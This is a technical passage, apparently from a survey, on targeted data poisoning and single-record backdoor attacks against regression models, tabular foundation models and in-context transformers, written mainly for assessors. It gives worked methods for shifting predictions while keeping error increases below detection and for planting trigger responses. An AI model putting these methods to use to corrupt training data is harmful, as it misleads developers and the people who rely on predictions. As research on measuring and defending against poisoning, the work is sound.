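When S comes from the training records and there is no penalty, x_t′S⁻¹x_t equals n × h. In the house example, the shift of −30 thousand must therefore raise the MSE by at least 30² / (5 × 0.6) = 300, which is the rise that the false label caused. The false label reached this minimum because falsifying a label at the target's position, like adding copies of the target, changes the coefficients in the direction that produces a given shift with the smallest average squared change in predictions.

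An attacker can therefore move predictions for unusual inputs with the least increase in the MSE. The value of n × h is large for an input far from most of the data, because few other inputs share the direction in which the model has to change. Its average over the training data equals the number of coefficients, so moving a typical prediction by one residual standard deviation raises the MSE by at least 10% in a model with ten coefficients, but by less than 0.4% in one with 276. If the clean records do not vary at all in some direction, an attack can avoid raising the MSE entirely, and the trigger-based attack in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* depends on this.

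The pattern extends beyond linear models. The least side damage for a shift of one unit is called the Christoffel function, and mathematicians have studied it for much richer families of functions. *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (2018) reports that, in most cases, its values outside the region containing the data are negligible compared with its values inside.

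Some evidence also comes from real data, though it concerns classification. When Meyer and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than a set amount, they found large differences in robustness between Black and White people in states with very few Black people in the data, such as Wisconsin (2.6%). The differences were minimal in states with more balanced data. They suggest that better representation makes predictions more robust, which fits the formula. But whether the predicted class can be changed also depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold between classes, so leverage may not explain the whole difference.

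### A worked example

Suppose a model has 1,000 training records and ten uncorrelated, standardised features (each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1). Ignoring the constant, a target's leverage, h, is the sum of its squared feature values divided by 1,000. That sum is 10 for a typical target, so h = 0.01, and 100 for the unusual target in this example, so h = 0.1.

The attacker adds ten copies of the target with false labels at distance r from the clean prediction, so just under 1% of the training data is poisoned. Distances are in multiples of σ, the standard deviation of the noise in honest labels, and the clean MSE is assumed to be σ².

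| Target | Distance of false labels | Shift in the prediction | Rise in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (h = 0.01) | 3σ | 0.27σ | 0.7% |
| Unusual (h = 0.1) | 3σ | 1.5σ | 2.3% |
| Typical (h = 0.01) | 30σ | 2.7σ | 74% |
| Unusual (h = 0.1) | 30σ | 15σ | 225% |

When the false labels are only 3σ away, a distance that a few honest records would match by chance, the typical prediction hardly moves. The unusual prediction moves more than five times as far, yet the MSE rises by only about half of the 4.5% sampling error on a test set of 1,000 inputs. Labels ten times as far away move either prediction ten times as far, but they also multiply the side damage by a hundred, which a developer could hardly miss. With labels 3σ away, shifting the typical prediction by 1.5σ would take 100 copies instead of ten and raise the MSE by 22.5%.

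If the attacker can also choose the features, ten records placed about 3.2 times as far out as the typical target would raise the MSE by 2.3% and move the target's prediction by 0.47σ instead of 0.27σ. A typical target would still not be easy to move.

Yes-or-no columns make inputs with a leverage of 0.1 common, though such inputs would practically never occur if the ten features were independent and normally distributed. Suppose one column marks thatched roofs, and only ten of the 1,000 houses sold have one. After standardisation, a "yes" in that column lies about ten standard deviations from the average, which alone gives a leverage of about 0.1. The model has only ten sales from which to learn how a thatched roof affects the price, so ten added false sales make up half of the evidence and move the prediction halfway to the false label. The predictions for the ten real thatched houses also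 move, by about 1.5σ each, while those for the other 990 hardly move at all. Averaged over all 1,000 houses, these changes produce the 2.3% rise in the table.

The formulas also show how much a developer can learn from the overall MSE. On 1,000 test inputs, a rise of 9% is two standard errors. An attacker who keeps the rise below that can move the typical prediction by up to 0.95σ and the unusual one by up to 3σ. On 100,000 test inputs, the limits fall to about 0.3σ and 0.95σ. A larger test set helps here because changing one prediction of a linear model also changes others, whereas it would not help against a change confined to a single input. It helps less when the model has many coefficients, because the damage to each of the other predictions is smaller.

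### Why limits on values decide the outcome

In the insertion formula, the shift is proportional to r, so a single record can move the prediction by any amount if nothing restricts the false label. Adding one sale of a 140-square-metre house at about 293 thousand euros would lower the prediction for that house from 416 to 370 thousand. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. For least squares it is zero, because one bad record is enough however many clean ones there are.

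Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove the stronger result that an attacker with unrestricted records can make least squares learn any coefficients they choose, at any poisoned fraction above zero, even with regularisation. Their paper is about indiscriminate attacks, but the proof also applies to targeted ones, because the attacker can choose a model that mispredicts a single target and is as accurate as possible elsewhere.

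Each record pulls on the coefficients in proportion to its residual times its features, and training stops when these pulls cancel out. The attacker therefore calculates the clean records' total pull at the chosen model and adds a record with an equal and opposite pull. Suppose the attacker wants the house-price model to predict 290 thousand euros for every house. The five clean sales then have residuals of −100, −60, 20, 60 and 130 thousand. These add up to 50, and their products with the floor areas add up to 16,600. The attacker needs a record with a residual of −50 and a product of −16,600, which means a house of 332 square metres sold for 240 thousand. Retraining on all six sales gives a flat line at 290 thousand.

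In a classifier such as logistic regression, a record that the chosen model classifies correctly has less influence on the fit as the model becomes more confident about it. This limits how strongly a poisoned record can support the chosen model, however extreme its features. Lu and colleagues use this limit to calculate a threshold ratio of poisoned to clean records, below which no attack can produce the chosen model. Squared error has no such limit, so the threshold for least squares is zero.

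Even with no limit on values, an attacker who shifts the target's prediction also causes side damage. In the worked example, moving the typical prediction by 10σ with one copy of the target would take a label about 1,010σ away, and the MSE would rise to eleven times its clean value. Even so, a small poisoned fraction does not protect the model by itself. The outcome depends on the range of values that the developer accepts, the number of records, and the target's leverage.

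If the same fixed range applies to all labels, predictions near one end of it are the most exposed to a push towards the other end. For example, if the agency accepts prices from 150 to 500 thousand euros, an attacker can put a false label up to 266 thousand below the prediction for the 140-square-metre house, but only up to 84 thousand above it. One added record can therefore lower the prediction by about 100 thousand or raise it by about 32 thousand.

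Increasing the ridge penalty also limits the attack, because it reduces leverage. Meyer and colleagues found that a larger λ made more predictions robust but somewhat reduced accuracy. In the worked example, a penalty large enough to halve every feature's weight would also halve the leverage, so the ten false labels at 3σ would move the typical prediction by 0.14σ instead of 0.27σ. But the model would lose a quarter of the variance that its features explain, which is a lot to give up for protection against an attack that may never happen.

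### Changing one coefficient and leaving the others

Some attackers care more about changing a coefficient than about changing any one prediction. People use coefficients to judge how much a feature matters, so changing one can mislead them about, say, whether a treatment works. Li and colleagues study an attacker who can add one record of limited overall size. They measure size as the square root of the sum of the record's squared feature values and squared label, and they derive a formula for the record within the limit that moves one chosen coefficient furthest.

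They tried it on a model that predicts returns on the Istanbul stock exchange from those of seven international indexes, using 536 records. One record of size 0.2 changed the fourth coefficient greatly, but also changed the sixth and seventh significantly. So they added a second aim, to keep the sum of the squared changes in the other coefficients small. No simple formula solves this problem, but solving a sequence of easier problems led to the best solution in their tests. With a record of size up to 1, they greatly increased the fourth coefficient while the others stayed almost unchanged. In another test they reduced the sixth to zero and left the rest unchanged.

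A single record of that size can stand out, so Li and colleagues propose splitting it. If the attacker divides every value in the record by √K and adds K copies, the effect on the model is the same. When the first record, of size 0.2, was split into 16 copies of size 0.05, the copies looked like ordinary data in their scatter plots. But shrinking a record of size 1 to 0.05 would take 400 copies, a poisoned fraction of 43%. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can change one coefficient without disturbing the others, but not that an attacker can do so inconspicuously with few records.

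They also considered an attacker who can make coordinated changes to the features throughout the training data. They used this attack on a dataset of 1,599 red wines to increase the coefficient for density in a model of wine quality. The error stayed low on the altered training data but became very large on the test data, so a developer who looked only at the training error would not have noticed the attack.

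An attack that preserves the other coefficients can still change the other predictions. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, as two stock indexes might. If the attacker raises the coefficient of one by s and leaves the other alone, the average squared change in the predictions is s². If they also lower the second coefficient by 0.9s to compensate, the average squared change is 0.19s². The second attack is harder to notice by monitoring the errors but easier to notice by reading the coefficients.

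## Estimating the worst case for nonlinear models

Unlike linear models, many nonlinear models confine the effect of a false record to a small region around the target, so an attacker can shift the target's prediction a lot with almost no effect on other predictions. For a few of these models, an assessor can still calculate the shift exactly. For the rest, especially neural networks, the available methods can find strong attacks or estimate their effect, but cannot rule out a stronger one.

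### Models that predict from nearby records

Nearest-neighbour regression stores the training records and predicts the average label of the k records closest to the input. With k = 5, an attacker can add three records right beside the target, each with a label that differs from the clean prediction by r. These replace three of the five original neighbours, and the prediction moves by 0.6r if the labels of the remaining two average to the clean prediction. Adding five records would move it by r, however large the training set is.

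In a training set of 1,000 records, the added records would be among the five nearest neighbours of only about 0.5% of inputs. If the false labels are at a distance of 3σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise in honest labels, the target's prediction moves by 1.8σ and the MSE rises by about 1%. In the ten-coefficient linear model from the earlier example, the same shift at a typical target would raise the MSE by at least 32%. Some versions of the method weight neighbours in inverse proportion to their distance. A single exact copy of the target then gets all the weight, and the prediction equals the false label.

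A regression tree uses yes-or-no questions about the features to sort inputs into groups called leaves, and predicts the average training label in each leaf. If the target falls into a leaf with 20 training records, five added records make up a fifth of the new total and move the prediction by 0.2r. The prediction for every other input in the leaf moves by the same amount. If the training set has 1,000 records, the leaf covers about 2% of inputs, and false labels 3σ from its original average would raise the MSE by about 0.7%.

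This calculation assumes that the tree keeps the same leaves after retraining, but false records can change them. Separating the five false records from the 20 honest ones would reduce the sum of squared residuals by 4r². When r = 3σ, the reduction is 36σ², which is more than the leaf's ordinary noise (about 20σ²). A tree that allows leaves of five records may therefore put the false records in their own leaf. The target would fall in that leaf too, and its prediction would move by the full r. A minimum of 20 records per leaf rules out this split.

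A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training records. A given record appears in about 63% of the resamples. If the trees split until they have separated all the records, each tree whose resample includes a false copy of the target predicts the copy's label for the target, so one false copy moves the forest's prediction by about 0.63r.

This probably explains why one false row flipped the random forest's prediction 98.7% of the time in Alparslan's classification experiments, since most of the trees would have been trained on that row. The rate was 52% for CatBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Both models ran at default settings, and stronger limits on the trees might lower the rates.

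### How kernel width sets the side damage

Kernel ridge regression is a smoother way of predicting from nearby records. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the kernel width. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training records, and k_x the list of similarities between x and each record. The prediction is

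f(x) = k_x′ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

where I is the identity matrix, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and y holds the labels minus a fixed baseline, which the model adds back at the end. The label weights again depend only on the features, so the earlier rule for finding the worst set of false labels remains exact.

The formula also gives the side damage. If a false label at the target's position x_t moves the target's prediction by s, the prediction for any other input x moves by

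s × q(x) / q(x_t), where q(x) = k(x, x_t) − k_x′ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_{x_t}.

The first term of q is the similarity between x and the target, and the second is the part of that similarity that the existing records already account for. With a narrow kernel, q falls almost to zero a short distance from the target.

In the five invented house sales, the attacker recorded the 140-square-metre house at 370 thousand euros instead of 420. The table shows how the predictions change in the linear model and in two kernel models with λ = 0.25, in thousands of euros:

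| Model | 60 m² | 80 m² | 100 m² | 120 m² | 140 m² (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Kernel, width 40 m² | +0.6 | +2.5 | −1.7 | −14.6 | −29.6 |
| Kernel, width 5 m² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |

The wide kernel shifts the prediction at the target by nearly the same amount as the linear model, but changes the other predictions much less. The narrow kernel gives a larger shift at the target and affects only houses very close to it in size, which excludes the other four. The prediction for a house of 135 square metres would fall by about 24 thousand.

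A kernel width of 5 square metres is far too narrow for five sales, because the model would predict little more than the baseline for sizes between them. But with thousands of sales, a narrow kernel may well be the most accurate. A developer who chooses the width only for accuracy therefore also determines, perhaps unknowingly, how hard an attack is to detect.

### Searching for the worst records

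When no formula gives the answer, an attacker or an assessor has to search. For a targeted attack, the two nested problems that Jagielski and colleagues describe take this form:

- Outer problem: choose poisoned records, within the permitted values, that minimise (f(x_t) − g)² + β × the average of (f(x) − f₀(x))² over a set of reference inputs.
- Inner problem: train f on the clean and poisoned records together.

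Here g is the prediction that the attacker wants for the target, f₀ is the clean model, and β sets how much side damage matters. At β = 0, the attacker ignores side damage. An assessor can solve the problem for several values of β to find how far the attacker can shift the target's prediction at each level of side damage.

The poisoned records are hard to optimize because they affect the outer objective only through training. Improving a record requires the gradient, the rate at which the outer objective changes with each of the record's values. The crudest way to compute it is to change one value at a time and retrain the model. For ten poisoned records, each with 20 features and a label, one gradient takes 210 retrainings.

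Implicit differentiation avoids this. At the end of training, the derivative of the training loss with respect to every weight is zero. If a poisoned record changes slightly, the weights have to change so that these derivatives stay at zero. This condition gives a system of linear equations,

H × (change in weights) = −(change in the loss derivatives caused by the record),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving it shows how the weights respond, and multiplying the response by the effect of the weights on the outer objective gives the gradient.

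For the falsified house sale, the method predicts that each extra square metre in the recorded floor area would lower the prediction for a 140-square-metre house by another 1.6 thousand euros. Retraining with a recorded area of 141 square metres lowers it from 386 to 384.4 thousand, as expected. The attacker would take such a step, retrain and calculate a new gradient. Jagielski and colleagues do this for one record at a time and stop when the objective hardly changes. They tried many ways of choosing the initial features and found that none did significantly better than picking training records at random.

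With 276 coefficients, H has about 76,000 entries, and solving the equations is easy. A model with a million weights has an H with a trillion entries, too many to store. Iterative methods solve the equations without computing all of H, and one solution works for all the poisoned records, but each step needs a pass over the training data. The method also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that this minimum moves smoothly when a record changes.

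The other approach treats the final weights as a function of the initial weights and the data, with each training step adjusting the weights slightly. The search runs a limited number of training steps, then applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. Training doesn't have to reach a minimum, so this approach suits neural networks better, but it needs the weights from every step. For a million weights of four bytes each, 100 steps take 400 megabytes and 10,000 steps take 40 gigabytes. Recalculating some of the weights instead of storing them saves memory but takes more time.

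Stopping early also distorts the gradient. If each training step closes 1% of the remaining gap to the final weights, 100 steps capture about 63% of a record's eventual effect. Real networks converge much more slowly in some directions than in others, so truncated training can miss nearly all of the effect in the slow directions. The attacker also has to guess the developer's initial weights and the order of the records, or average over several guesses.

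Neither method works for trees or nearest neighbours, because their predictions jump rather than change smoothly. For these models, the assessor has to try candidate records directly, and copies of the target are an obvious place to start. For neural networks, a gradient search can stop at a mediocre attack, so the shift it finds is achievable but may not be the largest possible.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

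An assessor who wants to compare thousands of possible false records cannot retrain for each. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of a record from the clean model alone. They use the same matrix H as implicit differentiation. If the loss is half the sum of squared residuals, plus any penalty, adding a record with features x_c and a label at distance r from the model's prediction moves the target's prediction by approximately

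r × g_t′ H⁻¹ g_c,

where g_t and g_c list how the predictions for the target and for x_c change with each weight. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it extends the effect of a very small change in a straight line.

For a least-squares model and m copies of the target, the estimate is mhr, where h is the target's leverage. The exact shift is mhr / (1 + mh), so the estimate is too large by a factor of 1 + mh. With a leverage of 0.01, the estimate is 1% too large for one copy, 10% for ten and 100% for 100. For the sixth house sale, where the leverage is 0.6, the estimate is −27.6 thousand euros and the true shift is −17.25 thousand. Influence functions are therefore least accurate for unusual targets, which are also the easiest to attack. They can still be useful for ranking candidate records before retraining on the best few.

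In deep networks, the estimate can fail in more serious ways. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the starting assumption is false. The loss is also nearly flat in many directions, where H⁻¹ becomes very large, and it may curve downwards in others. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H, but the estimate then depends on the constant. In a direction with curvature 0.001, adding 0.01 divides the estimated effect by 11.

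A third problem is that retraining a network from another random starting point can lead to a different solution, which may change the prediction by more than the effect the assessor is trying to estimate. The only reliable check is to retrain several times with and without the suspected records and compare the average shift in the prediction with the estimate. If the two do not match for a handful of records, there is no reason to trust the estimates for thousands.

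### What is known about deep regression

Very little published evidence exists on single-target attacks against deep regression networks. Jagielski et al. tested only linear models. Müller et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. tested neural networks, but with indiscriminate attacks. Success rates from image classification cannot substitute for this evidence, because they cannot be converted into prediction errors in units such as milligrams or euros.

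An assessor can work out one extreme case without an experiment. If a network fits every training record exactly, adding one record with the target's features and a false label moves the target's prediction to that label, provided that no honest record has the same features. Many networks are large enough to fit their training data this closely, although early stopping and weight penalties may prevent it. The effect on other inputs depends on the network and its training, so an assessor would have to measure it.

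### When the developer transforms the data first

Developers seldom train on raw data. They rescale features, add powers of them, or cut a time series into overlapping windows, and an attacker who changes the raw data has to allow for these steps. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, use the chain rule to split the gradient into three factors:

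The effect of the raw data on the attacker's objective is the product of three terms: the effect of the weights on the objective, the effect of the transformed data on the weights, and the effect of the raw data on the transformed data.

The second factor comes from implicit differentiation. The third is a matrix that the attacker works out once for each transformation. If the developer applies several transformations in a row, the attacker multiplies the matrices for those transformations. The paper derives the matrices for adding a constant column, for adding powers of a feature, and for turning a time series into training records.

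In a time series, one value can appear in several training records. Suppose a buyer forecasts a company's quarterly profit from the two previous quarters. The third quarter's profit is then the label of one record and a feature in the next two, so altering one quarter's profit changes up to three records. Alfeld and colleagues imagine a seller who wants a high forecast and moves sales from one quarter to another, which may be legal.

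The poisoned fraction depends on whether the assessor counts values in the series or training records. A model that forecasts from the last seven values of a 100-value series has 93 training records. One false value in the middle is 1% of the series but affects eight records, or 8.6% of the training data.

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on 100 artificial series of this kind. The attacker tried to pull the model's coefficients towards chosen values, under a limit on the total change to the series. When they raised the limit from 0.25 to 2, the average remaining loss for the nearest goals fell only from 0.393 to 0.294. They also report that the attacker with the smallest limit shifted the model by 0.911, but they calculated this figure by subtracting a loss (half a squared distance) from a distance, so it has no clear meaning.

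This attack targets coefficients, so its results do not show how far a single forecast could move. An attacker could target a single forecast by changing only the first factor, but would also have to account for a direct effect on the forecast. The latest values in the series are both training data and inputs to the next forecast, so falsifying them changes that forecast directly as well as through the weights.

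Some transformations make an attack more local. A developer might replace each postcode with the average price of past sales there. In a postcode with five sales, adding five false ones priced r above that average would raise the feature by r/2 for every house in the postcode and leave it unchanged elsewhere. A few local records could therefore change the predictions of even a linear model trained on this feature.

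### Models that read the data at prediction time

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user gives it a table of labelled records, called the context, and a new input, and it returns a prediction without further training. If the context comes from a live database, a false record takes effect at the next prediction. Alparslan points out that the attacker can then delete the record.

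The clearest results on regression come from small research models. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers had learned to do linear regression from examples in their context. Each task had 20 features and 40 noise-free examples. In the targeted attack, the attacker replaced some of the examples to force a chosen prediction for one input.

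They prove that replacing one example can make a transformer with a single, simplified layer produce any prediction. This model takes one step of gradient descent, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and it cannot reject outliers. The attacker can draw the false example's features from the normal distribution and calculate the label, or choose a normal label and calculate the features. The proof does not guarantee that both will look normal at once.

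Anwar and colleagues then used gradient search to attack eight-layer transformers, and averaged the results over 1,000 tasks and three training runs. Changing the features of one example moved the prediction very close to the attacker's target. An attacker who changed only labels usually had to change several examples. Longer contexts made the models more robust to a fixed number of false examples but not to a fixed proportion, and adding layers brought no consistent benefit. Training on attacked examples made the models considerably more robust. Models trained against attacks on three examples also resisted attacks on seven.

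Attacks designed for ordinary least squares transferred poorly to these transformers, and vice versa. Attacks even transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random initialization. An assessor therefore cannot rely on the linear formulas, or on a test of a similar model, to find the worst case for the model in use.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which examined larger, publicly available models, suggests why. It found that the predictions of one model, TabPFNv2, resemble a weighted vote over the labels in the context, in both regression and classification. In the classification tests, a handful of rows received most of the weight. This looks like nearest-neighbour regression with a learned measure of similarity, which suggests that a false row near the target could have a large and local effect. No simple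 rule reproduced the regression predictions of another model, TabICLv2.

The weights are not fixed, however. In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) examined five such models on four regression datasets, with 256 rows of context. In all five, changing one label changed how much other labels counted. Fixed weights still explained a median of 72% of the variation in predictions when Nguyen and colleagues redrew the labels from the same task. That may be good enough for a first estimate, but an attacker's labels would not come from the same task, so the approximation could be worse under attack.

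Alparslan's measurements, which cover only classification, show how this can help an attacker. When one false row flipped a prediction of the TabPFN model, that row received an average of 31% of the weight. Honest rows with the same label received another 45%, about four times their usual share. The false row thus succeeded mainly by increasing the weight of honest rows. Three false rows flipped 94% of the attacked predictions in the TabICL model and 97% in TabPFN. An honest duplicate of the target gave some protection, as a single false row flipped none of the 17 targets that had a duplicate.

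Trigger-based attacks also work with few rows. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) altered ten of 2,000 context rows in a network-intrusion dataset, setting a few features to an extreme pattern and labelling the rows "benign". TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of malicious traffic with the same pattern as benign, and TabICL 99.7%, while accuracy on ordinary traffic changed little. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when choosing 20% of the rows.

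These studies do not establish how far one false row can move a number predicted by TabPFN or TabICL. Measuring this is easier than for a deep network because neither model needs retraining. An assessor can run the model on the same input with and without the false row to measure the deviation, then repeat the comparison on other inputs to measure the side damage.

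## When a single poisoned record is enough

In linear regression, one poisoned record can control the prediction for every input that has a feature absent from the clean data. The attacker usually supplies that feature as a trigger at prediction time. Without a trigger, the attack works only on targets that already have such a feature.

### How one record plants a response

Suppose the estate agency's form has a field for metres of shared driveway, and all five houses in the invented sales have none. An attacker adds one sale of a 100-square-metre house with ten metres of shared driveway, at 200 thousand euros. The clean rule would predict 300 thousand. No other sale includes a shared driveway, so least squares attributes the whole difference to the driveway and sets its coefficient to −10 thousand euros per metre. The other coefficients stay the same, so the prediction for every house without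 a shared driveway does too.

The attacker can now choose the predicted price. The model predicts 416 thousand euros for the 140-square-metre house, and an owner who wants it to predict 370 thousand enters 4.6 metres of shared driveway. In general, if the planted coefficient is b, changing a prediction f(x) to a chosen number g takes a trigger of (g − f(x)) / b units, so the size of the trigger depends on the input.

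The trigger-based attack on linear regression mentioned earlier works the same way, but along any direction u in the feature space, which can be a single feature or a combination of several. For example, if a dataset gives floor area in both square metres and square feet, clean records never vary in the direction where the two figures disagree.

The attacker's record lies at a distance η along u, has the label 1, and is zero in every other direction. The developer uses ridge regression without a constant, and training minimises

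½ × (sum of squared weights) + ½C × (sum of squared residuals),

where a larger C means weaker regularisation. If no clean record has a component along u, the weight in that direction becomes

b = Cη / (1 + Cη²),

and the model predicts ηb for the poisoned record. With C = 1 and η = 3, b is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.9. Raising another input's prediction from 0.4 to 1 then takes a trigger of length 2.

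A longer poisoned record doesn't allow a shorter trigger. With η = 1, b would be 0.5 and a trigger of length 1.2 would be enough. A long record helps because it brings b close to 1/η, which the attacker can calculate in advance without access to the trained model.

### What the attacker has to know

In real data, clean records usually have small components along u, and fitting their labels works against the planted response. The first version of the proof, from 2025, bounds this effect without using any individual record. The attacker has to know C, K (a bound on the size of all labels and predictions), and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the sum of all clean records' absolute components along u.

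By Chebyshev's inequality, a general rule about how far a random quantity strays from its mean, the sum stays below μ + σ/√δ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (The proof prints σ² in place of σ, apparently by mistake.) No residual can exceed 2K, so the clean records' combined pull is at most C times

ŝ = 2K(μ + σ/√δ).

The model then predicts at least 1 − φ for the poisoned record, again with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

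η > (ŝ + √(ŝ² + 4φ(1 − φ)/C)) / 2φ.

Suppose σ is 0.3 and 1,000 clean records have an average absolute component of 0.01 along u, so μ is 10. With K = 1, C = 1, φ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ŝ is 26 and η has to be about 260. If the clean records had no component along u, η = 3 would be enough.

The number is large because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean record has the largest possible residual and pulls the same way. If the direction is uncorrelated with the other features and the clean model gives it no weight, the insertion formula for linear models gives a necessary length of about 3.3. An assessor who has the data should therefore calculate the effect directly rather than rely on the theorem's threshold. The theorem matters because it shows that an attacker can succeed without seeing the data.

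In a revised version from 2026, the attacker no longer has to find a suitable direction and instead draws one at random. This works because a random direction in a space with many features is nearly perpendicular to any given record. For linear classifiers, the revised proof requires only the number of records, the length of the longest one, the regularisation strength and a bound on the outputs. The guaranteed length is again very large. With 2,000 records, none with a cosine above 0.5 with the random direction, it is about 1,000 times the length of the longest clean record.

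### What happens to clean inputs

If clean data have no component along u, the clean and poisoned models make the same prediction on every clean input. The training objective splits into two problems, one for the weight along u and one for all the other weights. The clean records affect only the second problem and the poisoned record only the first, so adding the poisoned record changes only the weight along u. That weight doesn't affect predictions on clean inputs, because their component along u is zero.

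The least-side-damage formula for linear models leads to the same result. Let v be the average squared component of clean inputs along u, and suppose that this component is uncorrelated with the rest. The least possible rise in MSE from shifting the prediction at distance η by s is then

s²v / η²,

which goes to zero with v. However large the test set is, the developer cannot find the planted response by measuring errors on clean inputs.

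For other directions, the first version of the proof bounds the expected error on clean inputs. With n training records, this error is at most n/(n − 1) times the poisoned model's overall error, plus a term that vanishes if no clean input coincides with the poisoned record. For 2,000 records, the factor is 1.0005. Both errors measure the distance from an ideal predictor, but the theorem doesn't limit the poisoned model's overall error. If one extreme record distorts the whole fit, the bound therefore permits a large error on clean inputs too. The bound also concerns an average, so it doesn't limit the error of any single prediction.

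### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the trigger-based attack on two regression datasets of about 2,000 training records each, so one poisoned record was about 0.05% of the training data. The Parkinson's model predicts motor impairment from 19 features, mostly voice measurements. The abalone model predicts a shellfish's age from eight features, mostly physical measurements. In the first version of the attack, the attacker chose the direction in which each dataset varied least and placed a record at η = 1.

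On the Parkinson's data, with rescaled labels, the MSE on clean test inputs was 0.165 for the clean model and 0.166 for the poisoned one, a difference well within the standard deviation of 0.002 over five runs. On triggered inputs, the MSE relative to the attacker's chosen number was 3.852 for the clean model and 0.000 for the poisoned one. The clean model was not very good, since always predicting the average label gave an MSE of 0.202. On the abalone data, the clean model's MSE was 0.033, and the attack again produced the chosen number without significantly raising the error on clean inputs.

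The least variance was 6.5 × 10⁻¹² in the Parkinson's data and 0.0001 in the abalone data. The first value is so small probably because some voice measures are almost exact multiples of others. A shift of 1 at the poisoned record's position could thus raise the MSE by almost nothing on the Parkinson's data and by as little as 0.3% of the clean MSE on the abalone data. To check the case of exactly zero variance, the researchers also added a column of zeros to the clean data and planted the response there. The clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions to two decimal places for 100 random test inputs.

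The attack error of zero does not by itself show that poisoning was needed. An attacker who knows the model's weights can solve for a trigger that produces the chosen number in any linear model with a nonzero weight along u, poisoned or not. Poisoning makes the required trigger smaller, or lets the attacker put it in a field that nobody checks. The size of the trigger therefore matters as much as the error. In the revised tests, the poisoned Parkinson's record was no longer than the longest clean record, but the paper reports triggers within that limit only for a spam filter.

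The revised tests also varied the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with unlimited queries could tune each trigger exactly. An attacker with one query used it on the poisoned record and had to use the true labels of the test inputs in place of the model's predictions. An attacker with no queries also had to assume that the planted response matched the false label. The attack was less accurate with less access, and more accurate with a longer poisoned record or a more accurate model. The revised version extends the proof to neural networks without constant terms, but the network tests all concern classification.

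### Targets that nobody alters

A homeowner who fills in the agency's form can add a trigger, but a hospital patient whose record comes straight from a laboratory usually can't. An assessor therefore has to find out who can edit each field between its source and the model. Someone who can edit fields freely may not need poisoning, since understating the floor area also lowers a valuation. Poisoning becomes worthwhile when someone checks the floor area but doesn't check the field used as the trigger, such as a shared driveway.

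If nobody can alter the target's input, this attack threatens only a target that already has a feature the other records lack. A rare category code is the most likely example. Suppose a dosing model has one yes-or-no column for each genetic variant, and the target is a patient whose variant appears in no clean record. A dishonest clinic contributes one invented patient with the same variant and a false dose. Under ordinary least squares, the model attributes the whole difference between the false dose and the dose it would otherwise predict to the variant, and the target's predicted dose is wrong by the same amount.

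Software that converts codes into columns usually creates one column for each code in the training data, so the false record may create the column that the attack uses. Before the attack, the software might have ignored the patient's unknown variant or rejected the input.

Genuine records with the same code as the false record reduce its effect. If the other coefficients are well determined, adding one false record to nine genuine ones moves the code's coefficient only a tenth of the way to the false value. A ridge penalty would also shrink the coefficient of a rare code. But the model would then no longer fit the false record exactly, so the record would pull slightly on the other coefficients unless all its other features were zero.

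To find exposed targets, an assessor can list the codes with fewer than, say, ten training records and the live inputs that carry them. The assessor also needs to check combinations of columns, because clean records may contain each value often but rarely or never contain them together. For example, if the model has a column for flats with private garages but no training record describes one, a single false sale can set that column's coefficient. If the model has only separate columns for flats and garages, honest sales of each would limit the false sale's effect.

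### How the poisoned fraction and regularisation set the effect

When clean records vary along the trigger's direction, the attacker needs more records or a longer trigger. Granziol and Flynn (2025) calculate the effect for ridge regression on random data in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. Each feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and the labels, half −1 and half 1, are independent of the features. The attacker takes a fraction θ of all records, chosen from those labelled −1, adds a trigger of length α to each, and changes the label to 1.

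Without regularisation, the average prediction for a new input with the trigger is

α²θ / (1 + α²θ).

(The paper prints twice this value, which cannot be right, because the prediction for a strong trigger would then approach 2 even though every poisoned record has the label 1.) This is the insertion formula for linear models again, with a leverage of α²/n for each poisoned record. The prediction gets halfway to the false label when θ = 1/α². That is a poisoned fraction of 1% for a trigger ten standard deviations long and 0.25% for one of twenty.

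Granziol and Flynn show that the planted response grows with the poisoned fraction and shrinks as regularisation increases, and that the poisoned fraction matters far more over the range they plot. Their formula also shows what regularisation costs. If there are far more records than features, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, added to the MSE, changes the average prediction to

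α²θ / (1 + λ + α²θ).

The same penalty multiplies the weight of an honest feature with a variance of 1 by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, honest features lose half their weight, but a strong trigger loses much less:

| α²θ | Response without a penalty | Response with λ = 1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 9% |

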